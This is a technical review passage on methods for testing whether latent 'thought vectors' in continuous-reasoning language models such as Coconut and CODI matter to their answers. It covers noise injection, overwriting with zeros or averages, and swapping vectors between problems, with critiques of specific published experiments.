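*Additive* noise keeps the original vector and adds random numbers to it. The noise scale $\sigma$ has no upper limit, and the noisy vector gets longer as $\sigma$ increases.

*Mixing* fades the original out while it fades the noise in. At $r=0$ the model gets its own vector, and at $r=1$ it gets noise alone. The formula can also be written as

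$$\tilde z=(1-r)\left(z+\frac{r}{1-r}\epsilon\right),$$

so mixing at ratio $r$ amounts to adding noise at $\sigma=r/(1-r)$ and then shrinking the result. Ratios of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to $\sigma$ values of 0.25, 1 and 4. The shrinking is a second disturbance, and with weak noise it can be the larger of the two.

*Length-scaled* noise points in a random direction, and its length is a fixed multiple $\alpha$ of the vector's length. At $\alpha=1$ the noise is as long as the vector. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* adds this kind of noise to the prompt positions but uses one length for the whole prompt, so short and long vectors get about the same amount of noise. For thought vectors, it makes more sense to scale the noise to each vector separately.

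The cosine between the original vector and the disturbed one puts all three formulas on a common scale. It is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so for length-scaled noise

$$\cos(z,\tilde z)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}.$$

An $\alpha$ of 0.2 gives 0.98, an $\alpha$ of 1 gives 0.71, and an $\alpha$ of 5 gives 0.20. For additive noise, the same formula works with $\alpha$ replaced by the length of the noise divided by the length of the vector.

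### Why σ alone says little

The $\sigma$ in the additive formula is the spread of the noise in each coordinate, and a thought vector has hundreds or thousands of them. The squared length of the noise is the sum of $d$ squared random numbers, each averaging $\sigma^2$, so

$$\lVert\sigma\epsilon\rVert\approx\sigma\sqrt d.$$

GPT-2's vectors have 768 coordinates and Llama-3.2-1B's have 2,048. If a thought vector has a length of 24.4 in GPT-2 and 44.1 in Llama, then at $\sigma=1$ the noise in GPT-2, with a length of 27.7, is already longer than the vector. At $\sigma=100$, a level used in published tests, the noise has a length of about 2,771 in GPT-2 and 4,525 in Llama, which is about 114 and 103 times the length of the respective thought vectors.

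Noise on that scale erases the vector and may also leave the position unable to compute anything, including what it would have worked out from the question. Each layer of these models adds its output to a running total that starts from the input, so if the input is 100 times too long, the additions hardly change it. To remove the information without this side effect, a tester can shrink the noisy vector back to the original length, keeping its noisy direction.

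A paper that gives only $\sigma$ therefore omits the most important number, the ratio of the noise's length to the vector's. Noise at the same ratio can still affect models very differently. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, noise at $\sigma=2$ lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 24.2 points when it started at step 0 and by 10.2 when it started at step 3. Llama's accuracy, pooled over the starting steps and measured with a single seed, fell by only 2.0 points from 54.3%. If $\sigma$ there is the spread per coordinate and the vectors have the lengths assumed above, the noise was a little over twice as long as the vector in both models. Llama's accuracy fell further with more noise, to 49.0% at $\sigma=3$, 43.8% at 4, 36.0% at 6 and 32.6% at 8. Stopping at $\sigma=2$ because GPT-2's accuracy had already dropped sharply would have made Llama's vectors look almost irrelevant.

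### Coconut with noise mixed in

In *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025) ran one of the clearest graded noise tests to find out whether Coconut's thought vectors contain meaning that the model needs or merely hold a place in the sequence. They trained Coconut on GPT-2 with Hao and colleagues' settings, including six thought vectors per problem, and tested it on GSM8K.

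An ordinary Coconut model gives the same answer every time, so Wang and colleagues used dropout to get several different attempts at each problem. Dropout switches off a random part of a network's activations during training, and testers normally disable it. Wang and colleagues left it on during the latent steps, at the rate used in training, and disabled it while the model wrote its answer. They drew five samples per problem and mixed noise into the thought vectors at ratios from 0 to 1.

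Their main measure was Pass@5, the percentage of problems for which at least one of the five answers is right. They also reported the mean number of correct answers among the five. Dividing that number by five gives the accuracy of a single sample, in the fourth column here:

| Ratio $r$ | Pass@5 (%) | Correct out of five | Single-sample accuracy (%) | Different answers out of five | Majority answer same as at previous level (%) |
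|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.0 | 39.20 | 1.55 | 31.0 | 1.86 | – |
| 0.2 | 38.67 | 1.50 | 30.0 | 1.92 | 76.35 |
| 0.4 | 34.80 | 1.24 | 24.8 | 2.22 | 67.32 |
| 0.6 | 20.32 | 0.55 | 11.0 | 2.56 | 44.73 |
| 0.8 | 15.62 | 0.37 | 7.4 | 2.62 | 49.43 |
| 1.0 | 12.59 | 0.32 | 6.4 | 2.49 | 53.83 |

When the model gets only noise, single-sample accuracy falls from 31% to 6.4%, about a fifth of its clean value. Pass@5 falls less, to about a third of its clean value, because a problem needs only one correct attempt out of five. The single-sample figures are therefore better for comparing this test with others.

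Wang and colleagues were struck that Pass@5 stayed at 12.59% under complete noise. They concluded that Coconut can answer many problems without its thoughts, and questioned how much the thoughts contribute. The results partly support them. At $r=1$ the model averages 0.32 correct answers per problem in five attempts. Since these all fall on the 12.59% of problems it solved at least once, it was right about 2.5 times out of five on those problems. If it had been guessing, with the same 6.4% chance per attempt on every problem, Pass@5 would be about 28%. The model can therefore often solve a small group of problems even when its vectors are complete noise.

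The rest of the model's accuracy depended on the vectors not being noise, but that doesn't mean it depended on the information they carried about the problem. GPT-2 models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained to answer immediately got 16.8% on the same benchmark, well above the 6.4% this model got with noise, so the noise itself probably did some harm.

The last column of the table compares each noise level with the one before it, not with the clean run. The 53.83% at $r=1$ is agreement with the answers at $r=0.8$, which were mostly wrong. Agreement with the clean run at $r=0.4$ could be from 44% to 91%, and at higher noise levels the figures set no lower limit. The table also gives no baseline for chance disagreement. Two undisturbed batches of five dropout samples would disagree on some problems, so the 24% of majority answers that changed at $r=0.2$ can't all be attributed to the noise.

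### How close the noisy vectors stay to the originals

Accuracy fell unevenly in this test. More than half of the total loss came between ratios of 0.4 and 0.6. Was that the point where the noise took over? Wang and colleagues don't give the variance of their noise or the length of their vectors, so the following calculation is an illustration. It assumes noise with variance 1 in each coordinate and a vector length of 24.4:

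$$\cos(z,\tilde z)\approx\frac{(1-r)\lVert z\rVert}{\sqrt{(1-r)^2\lVert z\rVert^2+r^2d}}$$

| Ratio $r$ | Noise length ÷ length of what remains of the vector | Cosine with the original | Single-sample accuracy (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 30.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 24.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.70 | 0.51 | 11.0 |
| 0.8 | 4.54 | 0.22 | 7.4 |
| 1.0 | noise only | 0.00 | 6.4 |

On these assumptions, the noise becomes longer than what remains of the vector at a ratio of about 0.47, in the middle of the steep part. The cosine drops by 0.29 both between 0.4 and 0.6 and between 0.6 and 0.8, but accuracy falls by 13.8 points over the first interval and only 3.6 over the second. The vector seems to reach a threshold when it points about as much towards the noise as towards the original, by which point it has lost most of its use to the model.

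The assumed length is plausible. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, the six vectors of a run were on average 19 to 20 units from their common centre, so their typical length can't be smaller than that. Neighbouring vectors had an average cosine of 0.43, and if every pair in a run were that similar, the length would be about 28. The cosines at ratios of 0.4 and 0.6 would then change only slightly, to 0.83 and 0.56.

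The noise variance is the weak point in this explanation of the collapse. If the noise were a tenth as long as the vector, the cosine at $r=0.6$ would still be 0.99. Mixing would mainly shrink the vector to 40% of its length, and the collapse would have a different cause. Reporting the average lengths of the noise and the vectors would settle this.

### Why a little noise does little harm

At $r=0.2$, Pass@5 fell by only half a point, or about seven problems. Coconut's thought vectors have 768 dimensions but vary mostly along a few directions. Wang and colleagues argue that the drop was small because random noise spreads over all 768 dimensions, so it falls mainly on directions that don't matter and leaves the important ones almost intact.

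They measured this with an isotropy score, which is near 0 if the vectors vary along only one direction and 1 if they vary equally along all directions. Coconut's vectors scored about 0.013. Vectors that varied equally along 11 directions and not at all along the other 757 would get the same score. Only 1.4% (11/768) of the noise's squared length would fall in those 11 directions.

This explains why accuracy holds at 0.2, but it doesn't easily explain the collapse at 0.6. At that ratio, again assuming variance 1, the noise in the 11 directions would have a length of only $0.6\times\sqrt{11}\approx2$. The vectors' own spread of 19 to 20 would have shrunk to about 8, still four times the length of the noise. If only those directions mattered, accuracy should have fallen less than it did.

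One possible reason is that the directions with the most variation don't carry the numbers. Wang and colleagues found that the vectors form two clusters, one for each of the two positions that replace a written step. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, found a similar pattern in Coconut and CODI models on GPT-2. The main directions of variation tracked how far along the latent steps a vector was, and right and wrong runs followed nearly the same path in those directions. If the large directions mostly mark position, details such as 180 promotions may sit in smaller ones, where the noise does reach them.

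Another, simpler explanation for the flat start is that dropout was on throughout training, so the model had learned to work with slightly disturbed vectors. None of these explanations implies that the model ignores its vectors, because it can still use a number that survives a small disturbance.

### Noise in written and latent reasoning

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) argue in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* that latent reasoning must be more fragile than written reasoning, because writing a token removes small errors. Suppose the highest-scoring token leads the second-highest by 3 points and noise narrows the gap to 2. The model still writes the same token, and the next step starts from that token's clean embedding. In a latent step, the noisy hidden state becomes the next input, so the error carries over.

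They also give a formula for how the error grows. Let $\Lambda$ be the largest factor by which one latent step can stretch a difference between two inputs, and let fresh noise enter at each of $M$ steps. If $E_M$ is the resulting error in the last vector, then

$$\mathbb E\lVert E_M\rVert^2\le\frac{1-\Lambda^{2M}}{1-\Lambda^2}\,d\sigma^2,$$

or $M d\sigma^2$ if $\Lambda=1$. (Their theorem has an equals sign, but the proof supports only an upper limit.) With six steps and $\Lambda=1$, the error can grow to about 2.4 times the length of a single dose of noise. With $\Lambda=1.2$ it can grow to 4.2 times, and with $\Lambda=0.8$ to only 1.6 times. So noise in six vectors can be anything from a little worse to several times worse than noise in one, depending on a property of the model that the formula doesn't supply.

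Zou and colleagues compared a Coconut model with one that writes out its steps, both based on GPT-2, using 330 problems from GSM8K and 300 from ProsQA. The written-reasoning model's accuracy held at low noise and then dropped sharply, while Coconut's began to fall as soon as there was any noise. Zou and colleagues take this as confirmation that latent reasoning has no safety margin.

However, the noise entered the two models at different places. In the written-reasoning model, it went into the last hidden state just before the model scores tokens, where it can affect only the choice of the next token. In Coconut, it went into the vectors that the model reads back in, at every step. Part of the difference between the curves therefore comes from where the noise was added. A closer match would add noise to the embeddings of the written steps as the model reads them, scaled to the length of those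 embeddings.

Coconut's accuracy held up better on ProsQA than on GSM8K at the same noise levels. Zou and colleagues suggest that exploratory puzzles tolerate imprecise vectors while arithmetic needs exact ones. But in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's early-stopping tests, their Coconut model gave the same ProsQA answers with no thought vectors as with six, which suggests that noise did little harm because the model hardly relied on the vectors. Each ProsQA puzzle also has only two options, so a model that guesses would still get about half of them right.

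The same limit affects the curve that they derive to explain the results. If $\Delta$ is the lead of the correct token over its strongest rival and $C$ collects the constants of the model, the share of clean accuracy that survives is

$$A(\sigma)=\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt C\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula considers one rival only, so it approaches one half as the noise grows and never goes lower. That is about right for ProsQA. In arithmetic there are many wrong numbers to choose from, and accuracy can fall much further, as it did in Wang and colleagues' test. All of Zou and colleagues' results come from one seed, and with 330 problems an accuracy of 34% has a standard error of 2.6 points. The general shapes are more trustworthy than small differences between the curves.

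### Noise in models that never learned latent steps

In *NoisyCoconut*, Jerge and Evans (2026) added noise at 0 to 50 times the length of the hidden state. As noise increased, accuracy in all five models stayed nearly level at first, then fell steeply and flattened out near chance. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, fitted each model's results with an $R^2$ of at least 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit. Jerge and Evans suggest that this pattern may be a general property of how these models encode reasoning.

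None of the five models was trained in latent steps, although the name suggests a test of Coconut. The curves therefore can't show whether trained thought vectors carry reasoning. Jerge and Evans took ordinary released models, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and fed their hidden states back to them for up to eight steps at test time. One model, gpt-oss-20B, produced degenerate text this way even without noise, so they fed back the state from its first layer instead of its last.

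These models also wrote out their reasoning after the latent steps. In one problem about popcorn kernels in a pan, a run in English wrongly answered 247, while a disturbed run that switched into Chinese worked through every stage in text and got the correct answer, 285. When a model can still work out the answer in text, surviving accuracy is not evidence about the latent vectors that came before.

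They added noise for a different purpose, to use the agreement between five noisy runs as a sign of confidence. For this they chose a ratio of 0.2, which turns a vector only slightly (a cosine of about 0.98). The equations describe fading noise at every step, but the main experiments disturbed only the first hidden state, a difference that matters for replication.

On GSM8K, a majority vote over five noisy runs raised Qwen's accuracy from 71.0% to 78.2%. They also took the vote over five runs without noise, a control worth copying, and got 76.4%, so most of the improvement did not come from the noise.

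### Following the noise from step to step

An accuracy curve doesn't show whether the noise grew at each step, as Zou and colleagues expect, or whether the model corrected it. The model could correct it because every latent step can attend to the question again.

Duraipandian and colleagues measured the drift of the vectors directly. They added noise at $\sigma$ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and ran each problem three times. Then they computed, for each latent step,

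$$D_t=\frac{\lVert\tilde z_t-z_t\rVert}{\lVert z_t\rVert},$$

the distance between the disturbed and the clean vector as a fraction of the clean vector's length. At the two lower noise levels, the vectors drifted further on problems that the model got wrong than on those it got right. Drift was larger in Coconut than in CODI at every level (both in their SIM-CoT versions). That doesn't necessarily make Coconut less stable. Its vectors are shorter, so the same absolute shift is a larger fraction of them, as Duraipandian and colleagues point out.

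They added the noise to the input embeddings, not to the thought vectors, which distorted the question itself and everything the answer tokens could read directly from it. They also recorded only how far the vectors moved, not how the noise affected accuracy.

The measure would be more useful if the noise were added only to $z_1$ and the question were left clean. If $D_t$ then shrinks from step to step, the model is using the question to repair the damage. Accuracy could then survive even though the model normally uses $z_1$, so the tester would have to disturb every later vector too, or hold it at its noisy value, before concluding that the content of the vectors doesn't matter.

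## Overwriting vectors with zeros, averages or random values

Overwriting replaces the whole thought vector, whereas weak noise leaves most of it in place. The tester has no noise level to tune but has to choose a replacement, and the choice matters because a thought vector contains more than the facts of one problem.

### What each replacement removes

Take the third thought vector in the problem about the 600 employees. Part of it is common to all of the model's thought vectors, part is common to all third vectors, and the rest is specific to this problem:

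$$z_t(x)=\mu+(\mu_t-\mu)+\delta_t(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all steps and problems, $\mu_t$ is the average at step $t$, and $\delta_t(x)$ is the remainder. If the vector carries the 180 promotions, the 180 is in $\delta_3$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses a similar split to compare two of the replacements below. Replacing a vector with zeros removes both the average and the remainder, while replacing it with an average removes only the remainder.

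| Replacement | Formula | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | $0$ | everything in the vector | an empty position |
| Overall average | $\mu$ | the step and the problem | what all thought vectors share |
| Step average | $\mu_t$ | the problem | what marks the step |
| Random vector of matched length | $\lVert z_t\rVert\,\epsilon/\lVert\epsilon\rVert$ | the direction | the length |

The step average is the best replacement for testing reasoning. A model may need a typical third vector in the third position, if only to track its position in the sequence. The step average provides that while removing the 180. If zeros change the answer but the step average doesn't, the model probably needed the usual signal at that position rather than the details of the problem.

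*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a model rather than a neutral one. Llama's first layer turns a zero vector into a zero query, which matches every earlier position equally well, so the position takes in a plain average over the whole question. GPT-2 adds a position embedding to every input, so its first layer receives only the position embedding. With CODI, the effect also depends on whether the tester inserts the zeros before or after the small network between steps. If they go in before it, any bias terms in the network turn them into a fixed nonzero vector.

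Averages tend to be too short, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel out. If the vectors at one step have equal lengths and an average cosine of $c$ between problems, then

$$\lVert\mu_t\rVert\approx\sqrt c\,\lVert z_t\rVert,\qquad \cos(z_t,\mu_t)\approx\sqrt c.$$

With $c=0.5$, the average has only 71% of the usual length, though the tester can rescale it. With $c=0.96$, it has 98% of the length and almost the same direction as the original. Something like the second case may happen in practice. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) plots Coconut's vectors on Llama-3.1-8B, and the vectors for different problems converge to nearly the same point after two steps. Overwriting such a vector with the step average changes it very little but removes everything specific to the problem. If answers change anyway, the small difference must have carried information, and an unfamiliar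 input is unlikely to have caused the change.

The tester also decides which problems go into the average. Averaging over copies of the 600-employee problem with different numbers removes information about the original numbers but keeps information about the operations, while averaging over all of GSM8K removes both.

A random vector of matched length avoids the shrinking, but its direction is nearly perpendicular to the vectors the model normally processes. Drawing it from a normal distribution with the mean $\mu_t$ and covariance of the real vectors at that step makes it less unusual. It then varies in the same directions as real thought vectors but contains no information about the problem being solved.

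### Overwriting one step at a time

Li and colleagues set one of the six vectors to zero, let the model recompute the later ones, and counted how often the final answer changed. They tested both Coconut and CODI, each with three base models: GPT-2, Llama with 1 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They used GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, which has 1,221 test questions with five options each. One question of this kind asks what Google Maps and other GPS services have replaced, and the answer is "atlas".

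The changed-answer rate reached about 0.1 to 0.2 or higher on GSM8K with several base models, but stayed mostly below 0.1 on CommonsenseQA. In several cases the rate peaked at the middle steps. Coconut's answers generally changed more often than CODI's on the same base model, and the stronger base models had much lower rates.

Li and colleagues take the gap between the two datasets as a sign that arithmetic relies more on latent computation. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues provide separate evidence for this in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, a report on a short research project with CODI on Llama-3.2-1B. They trained a three-mode model on both tasks. Latent steps raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 36.7% to 41.6%, but on CommonsenseQA it scored 66.9% with them and 67.2% without. Overwriting vectors that add nothing should change few answers.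 The answer format may also contribute to the gap, since a slight disturbance can turn a number into any other number, while a multiple-choice answer changes only if the model comes to prefer one of the four other options.

The lower rates in stronger models are ambiguous. A stronger model may rely less on any single vector, or its answer may lead the alternatives by such a wide margin that the same disturbance doesn't change it. Measuring how much the probability of the original answer shifts would help to tell these explanations apart.

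Part of the difference between Coconut and CODI could come from the zeros themselves. Li and colleagues define a thought vector as the last-layer hidden state that serves as the next input. Coconut feeds that state in directly, but CODI first passes it through its small network. If the zeros went in before that network, Coconut received actual zeros as input, while CODI received the network's nonzero output.

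To check that their results didn't depend on zeros, Li and colleagues compared six interventions:

- zeros
- the overall average
- the step average
- the original vector plus noise
- the overall average plus noise
- the step average plus noise

The interventions that changed the vector substantially gave similar patterns across the steps, while the weaker or noisier ones mostly lowered the rates. Li and colleagues therefore kept zeros, which need no tuning and work the same way on every model. They show this comparison only for CODI on Llama, where it supports their claim about which steps matter more. It gives less support to the size of the rates, which varied with the replacement. Li and colleagues also warn that strong interventions such as zeroing may push the model off-distribution.

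Other work on CODI points to different steps. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* identifies early vectors, such as the second, as "causal hubs" with disproportionate control over the output. Cywinski and colleagues found the intermediate results of three-step problems in the third and fifth vectors. *Scratchpad Thinking* reports that even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps calculate with them. At least some of this disagreement may come from how the vectors are numbered. Cywinski and colleagues count the hidden state at the start marker as the first vector. If it is counted as step 0 instead, their third and fifth vectors become steps 2 and 4. Problem length could also explain some of the disagreement, because a GSM8K average mixes two-step and five-step problems and can peak in the middle even if no one kind of problem does.

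### Why single-step tests can miss reliance

Suppose that $z_3$ and $z_4$ both carry the 180 promotions. Overwriting either one leaves the copy in the other, so the answer stays at 360 both times, even though the model needs at least one copy to get it. A tester who overwrites an earlier vector but holds the later ones at their original values will preserve any copies in the later ones.

Recomputing the later vectors doesn't solve the problem, because the model may work out the 180 again. It can attend to the question at every later position, and the question still contains the 600 and the 30%. Cywinski and colleagues observed that their model could partly calculate the intermediate results and the final answer from the prompt alone.

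Li and colleagues also found that information takes several routes through the latent steps. They zeroed step $t$, stopped the loop at a later step $s$, and measured how far the probabilities for the correct answer had shifted. This gives an influence $W_{t,s}$ for every pair of steps. The share of influence that passes between neighbouring steps is

$$\text{locality}=\frac{\sum_t W_{t,t+1}}{\sum_{t<s}W_{t,s}}.$$

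When reasoning was written out, locality on GSM8K was at least 0.6 for all three base models, so most of the influence went from one step to the next. Locality was much lower for latent reasoning. In Coconut, the strongest link from an early step often went straight to the last step, and overwriting a middle step leaves such a link intact.

The remedy is to overwrite each step alone, then every pair, then all six, and to compare the answers problem by problem. Here are three invented cases:

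| Overwritten | Problem A | Problem B | Problem C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_3$ | same answer | changed | same answer |
| $z_4$ | same answer | same answer | same answer |
| $z_3$ and $z_4$ | changed | changed | same answer |
| all six | changed | changed | same answer |

In problem A, either vector is enough when the other is overwritten, so a single-step test would have missed both. Problem B depends on $z_3$. In problem C, the content of the vectors doesn't affect the answer. Overwriting a pair also gives the model twice as much unfamiliar input as overwriting one vector, which could change some answers by itself. Repeating the pair tests with step averages instead of zeros reduces this risk.

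Overwriting each of the six vectors alone, each of the 15 pairs, and all six together takes 22 runs. On the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, that is about 29,000 answers. At the 0.09 seconds per problem that Hao and colleagues measured for Coconut on GPT-2, the runs would take about 44 minutes. Testing all 63 combinations of the six vectors would take about two hours, so with a small model there is little reason to stop at pairs.

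The single-step rates alone can't replace these runs. For example, the rates for the six steps might be 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The share of problems sensitive to at least one step could then be anywhere from 20%, if the same problems are affected each time, to 90%, if different problems are. Even 90% would leave out problems like A.

Comparing overwriting with stopping early also helps. Stopping after $z_3$ removes the last three positions, while overwriting $z_4$ to $z_6$ keeps those positions and removes only the vectors' original content. If stopping early lowers accuracy but overwriting doesn't, the model was using the positions to compute and didn't need that content.

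### Changes that come too late

An overwrite can also fail because of the attention cache. The answer uses the keys and values stored during the pass that reads $z_t$, so the tester has to replace $z_t$ before that pass. If the tester runs the whole loop, edits the saved list of vectors and then generates the answer from the old cache, accuracy won't change, and the result will look like proof that the vectors don't affect the answer.

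Overwriting the last layer's output at position $t$ alters the next vector, $z_{t+1}$, so the change takes effect one step late. The keys and values stored at $t$ stay the same because the model computed them before it produced that output.

The final vector needs particular care. Cywinski and colleagues' CODI model makes six latent passes but produces seven vectors, one at the start marker and one in each pass. It reads the first six but not the seventh, which comes out of the last pass, because the answer starts from the end marker and the stored cache. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied CODI on chains of polynomial calculations and found that the model combines its results at this boundary between thinking and answering.

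Cywinski and colleagues tested CODI on 200 prompts, made by filling 20 templates with 10 sets of numbers each. In one, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5, then each member recruits 2 more, so the steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The researchers replaced one vector at a time with an average over problems that had different intermediate values. Accuracy fell notably when they replaced the third vector, which holds the 8, or the fifth, which holds the 16, but not when they replaced any of the others. Even random replacements for the last two vectors didn't lower accuracy. Cywinski and colleagues suggest that the model no longer needs latent vectors once it has processed the second intermediate value.

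The random vectors may instead have come too late to matter. The evidence suggests that each explanation is right for one of the two vectors. Since the fifth vector did matter, the last two must be the sixth and seventh. The model never reads the seventh, so replacing it with anything would have left accuracy unchanged, and we can't learn anything about reasoning from that half of the result.

The model does read the sixth, in its final pass. Here another of their experiments helps. When they varied the number of latent passes, accuracy was highest with five, and a model that stops after five never reads the sixth vector. So on these problems the sixth vector is unnecessary, whatever one puts in it. A timing error throughout the experiment is unlikely too, because the same procedure changed answers at the third and fifth positions. (It sometimes changed them to the number one would predict,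 as the swapping tests show.)

This holds for problems with exactly two intermediate values. The problem about John's lawn requires three before the final multiplication, and a longer problem might well use the sixth vector.

A tester can catch timing errors by checking the probabilities of the answer tokens as well as the answers. In a deterministic run, if overwriting a vector with something very different leaves every probability exactly the same, the change never reached the answer. If the probabilities move a little but the answer stays the same, the vector affected the output but wasn't needed to produce that answer. The last vector is worth checking separately because no later vectors can pass a change on, so it can affect the answer only through its own stored keys and values.

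### Random replacement in visual models

The broadest test of random replacement comes from models that answer questions about images. They write text, produce a short block of latent vectors, then go back to text. The vectors are supposed to represent a helpful intermediate picture, usually a close-up of the relevant part of the image. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested four such systems, two of them both before and after reinforcement learning (RL). They replaced the vectors with zeros, with random noise, or with vectors computed from an unrelated image, and in a further run skipped them altogether. They also supplied "oracle" vectors, computed from the correct close-up. These are the accuracies in per cent on VisCoT, a dataset that three of the four systems had trained on:

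| Model | Own vectors | Unrelated image | Noise | Zeros | Skipped | Oracle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ILVR | 62 | 64 | 61 | 59 | 60 | 63 |
| LVR | 73 | 73 | 74 | 76 | 78 | 77 |
| LanteRn, before RL | 78 | 78 | 80 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| LanteRn, after RL | 83 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 83 |
| Monet, before RL | 76 | 75 | 71 | 41 | 78 | 77 |
| Monet, after RL | 83 | 81 | 82 | 85 | 83 | 86 |

Most replacements hardly changed accuracy, and LVR did better with no vectors than with its own. The exception is Monet before reinforcement learning, which lost 35 points when zeros replaced its vectors. It lost only one point with vectors from an unrelated image and gained two with no vectors, so the zeros evidently broke something, but the model did not need what its own vectors contained. Someone testing only with zeros would have wrongly concluded that Monet depends on its vectors.

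Viveiros and colleagues count a model as relying on its vectors only if it does significantly better with them than under *every* replacement. None of the six models met that standard on VisCoT or on two other benchmarks, BLINK and V\*. The rule makes sense, since if accuracy survives even one uninformative replacement, the original content wasn't necessary for it. But the standard is hard to meet on small benchmarks like BLINK (265 questions in this test) and V\* (191), which have too few questions to detect a loss of a few points. The VisCoT result is more convincing because it covers 3,000 questions. These results measure only net accuracy, so the models may still have changed some individual answers.

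Accuracy can survive overwriting because the vectors are empty or because the model ignores them. In LanteRn, the vectors for different images had an average cosine of 0.97 to 0.98, so they could hardly have contained much about any one image. But the oracle vectors did contain something, and LanteRn gained at most a point from them. Viveiros and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which a close-up shows nothing that isn't already in the full image, so the model had no reason to learn to use it. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) describes an architectural cause of the same shortcut. If the model can still access the cache of the original image when it answers, image information can bypass the latent vectors.

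To test the explanation, Viveiros and colleagues retrained LanteRn with the relevant region of the input image masked, so that the model could get its contents only from the oracle vectors. Accuracy was then 75% with oracle vectors and 59% to 61% with replacements. In another experiment, the model had to work out how one Tetris-like shape had turned and apply the same rotation to another. The vectors came from a picture of the rotated shape. Accuracy was 86% with oracle vectors and 25% to 30% with replacements, where guessing gives 25%. These control results show that replacement does lower accuracy when a model relies on its vectors, so the lack of an effect in the original models isn't a fault of the method.

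But the retrained model got only 33% of the rotation problems right when it used vectors it generated itself, because it had learned to use good vectors but not to produce them.

The visual results don't carry over directly to arithmetic. A number such as 180 falls somewhere between the close-up and the rotated shape. Unlike the close-up, which is in the image, the number isn't written in the question, but a model can sometimes calculate it from the question in one pass.

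*Beyond Visual Memory* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result on four benchmark sets, of which Viveiros and colleagues had used only V\*. Replacing the latent vectors with zeros, random vectors or fixed vectors changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points in any of six models. One of the six was Monet before reinforcement learning, so its collapse under zeros depends on the questions. In the tests by Viveiros and colleagues, it even gained two points under zeros on V\*.

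Guo and colleagues also tested the learned markers before and after the latent block, which the replacements had left in place. On questions that a model answered correctly with its latent block and wrongly without it, they removed the vectors and kept only the two markers. Most of the ILVR models and those trained with the paper's own method still answered 78% to 100% of these questions correctly. Zeroing the markers instead made some models loop, producing one latent block after another. A tester who overwrites thought vectors should therefore leave the markers unchanged, and add a run with the markers and no vectors to measure how much of the gain comes from the markers.

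## Swapping in vectors from other problems

When replacing a thought vector with noise or zeros changes the answer, the model may have lost information it needed, or the new vector may just have been unlike any it had processed before. Swapping in a vector that the same model produced at the same step of another problem (the donor) makes the second explanation unlikely, because that vector has a normal length and direction.

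Researchers can also predict the new answer after a swap, such as 390 when 150 promotions from the donor problem replace the original 180. If they replace the vector with zeros instead, they can predict only that the model will go wrong somehow.

The tester first runs the model on the donor problem and saves its vectors, then inserts one into the recipient's run, overwriting the original vector. The run is still unlike any training problem, because the recipient's question implies one value and the inserted vector implies another.

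### Random donors and their comparisons

The simplest donor is a random problem. Swapping in its vectors removes whatever the original vectors carried about the recipient problem, but the tester can't predict precisely what the model will answer, except that it might give the donor's answer if the tester swaps all the vectors at once.

As with overwriting, answers can survive a random swap because the model ignores its vectors or because the vectors contain nothing specific to the problem. The two problems may also have had almost the same vectors before the swap, which can be checked by measuring the average cosine between the originals and their replacements.

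On 300 GSM8K-Aug test problems, *CALR* compares the swap with giving every problem the same fixed sequence of vectors, giving each problem random vectors of matched length, and deleting the latent positions. If accuracy holds with the swap and the fixed sequence but falls with random vectors, the model needs vectors of the usual kind but doesn't need them to carry the facts of the problem. *CALR* also hides the question from the answering model while leaving it the vectors computed from that question, to test how well it can answer from the vectors alone.

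### Random swaps on MMLU

The best-known random swap comes from Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason with five thought vectors, following Coconut's stage-by-stage method. They then tested the models on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question that covers subjects from school level to professional level. They shuffled the questions once and gave each one the vectors from the question that landed in its place. For comparison, they did the same with written reasoning of up to five steps. All figures are percentages:

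| Model | Text: own steps | Text: swapped | Text: answers changed | Latent: own vectors | Latent: swapped | Latent: answers changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8 | 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 17.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2 | 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 | 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 | 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 23.1 |

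(LLaMA 2's text accuracy is identical to Qwen's and almost twice its own latent accuracy, so it may be a misprint.)

Swapping the written steps lowered the models' accuracy by 19 to 50 points, while swapping the vectors lowered it by at most 3.4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are placeholders and that the base model probably does the reasoning without them. They also pushed hidden states along directions associated with a concept, which generally affected the output much less at the thought positions than at the written steps.

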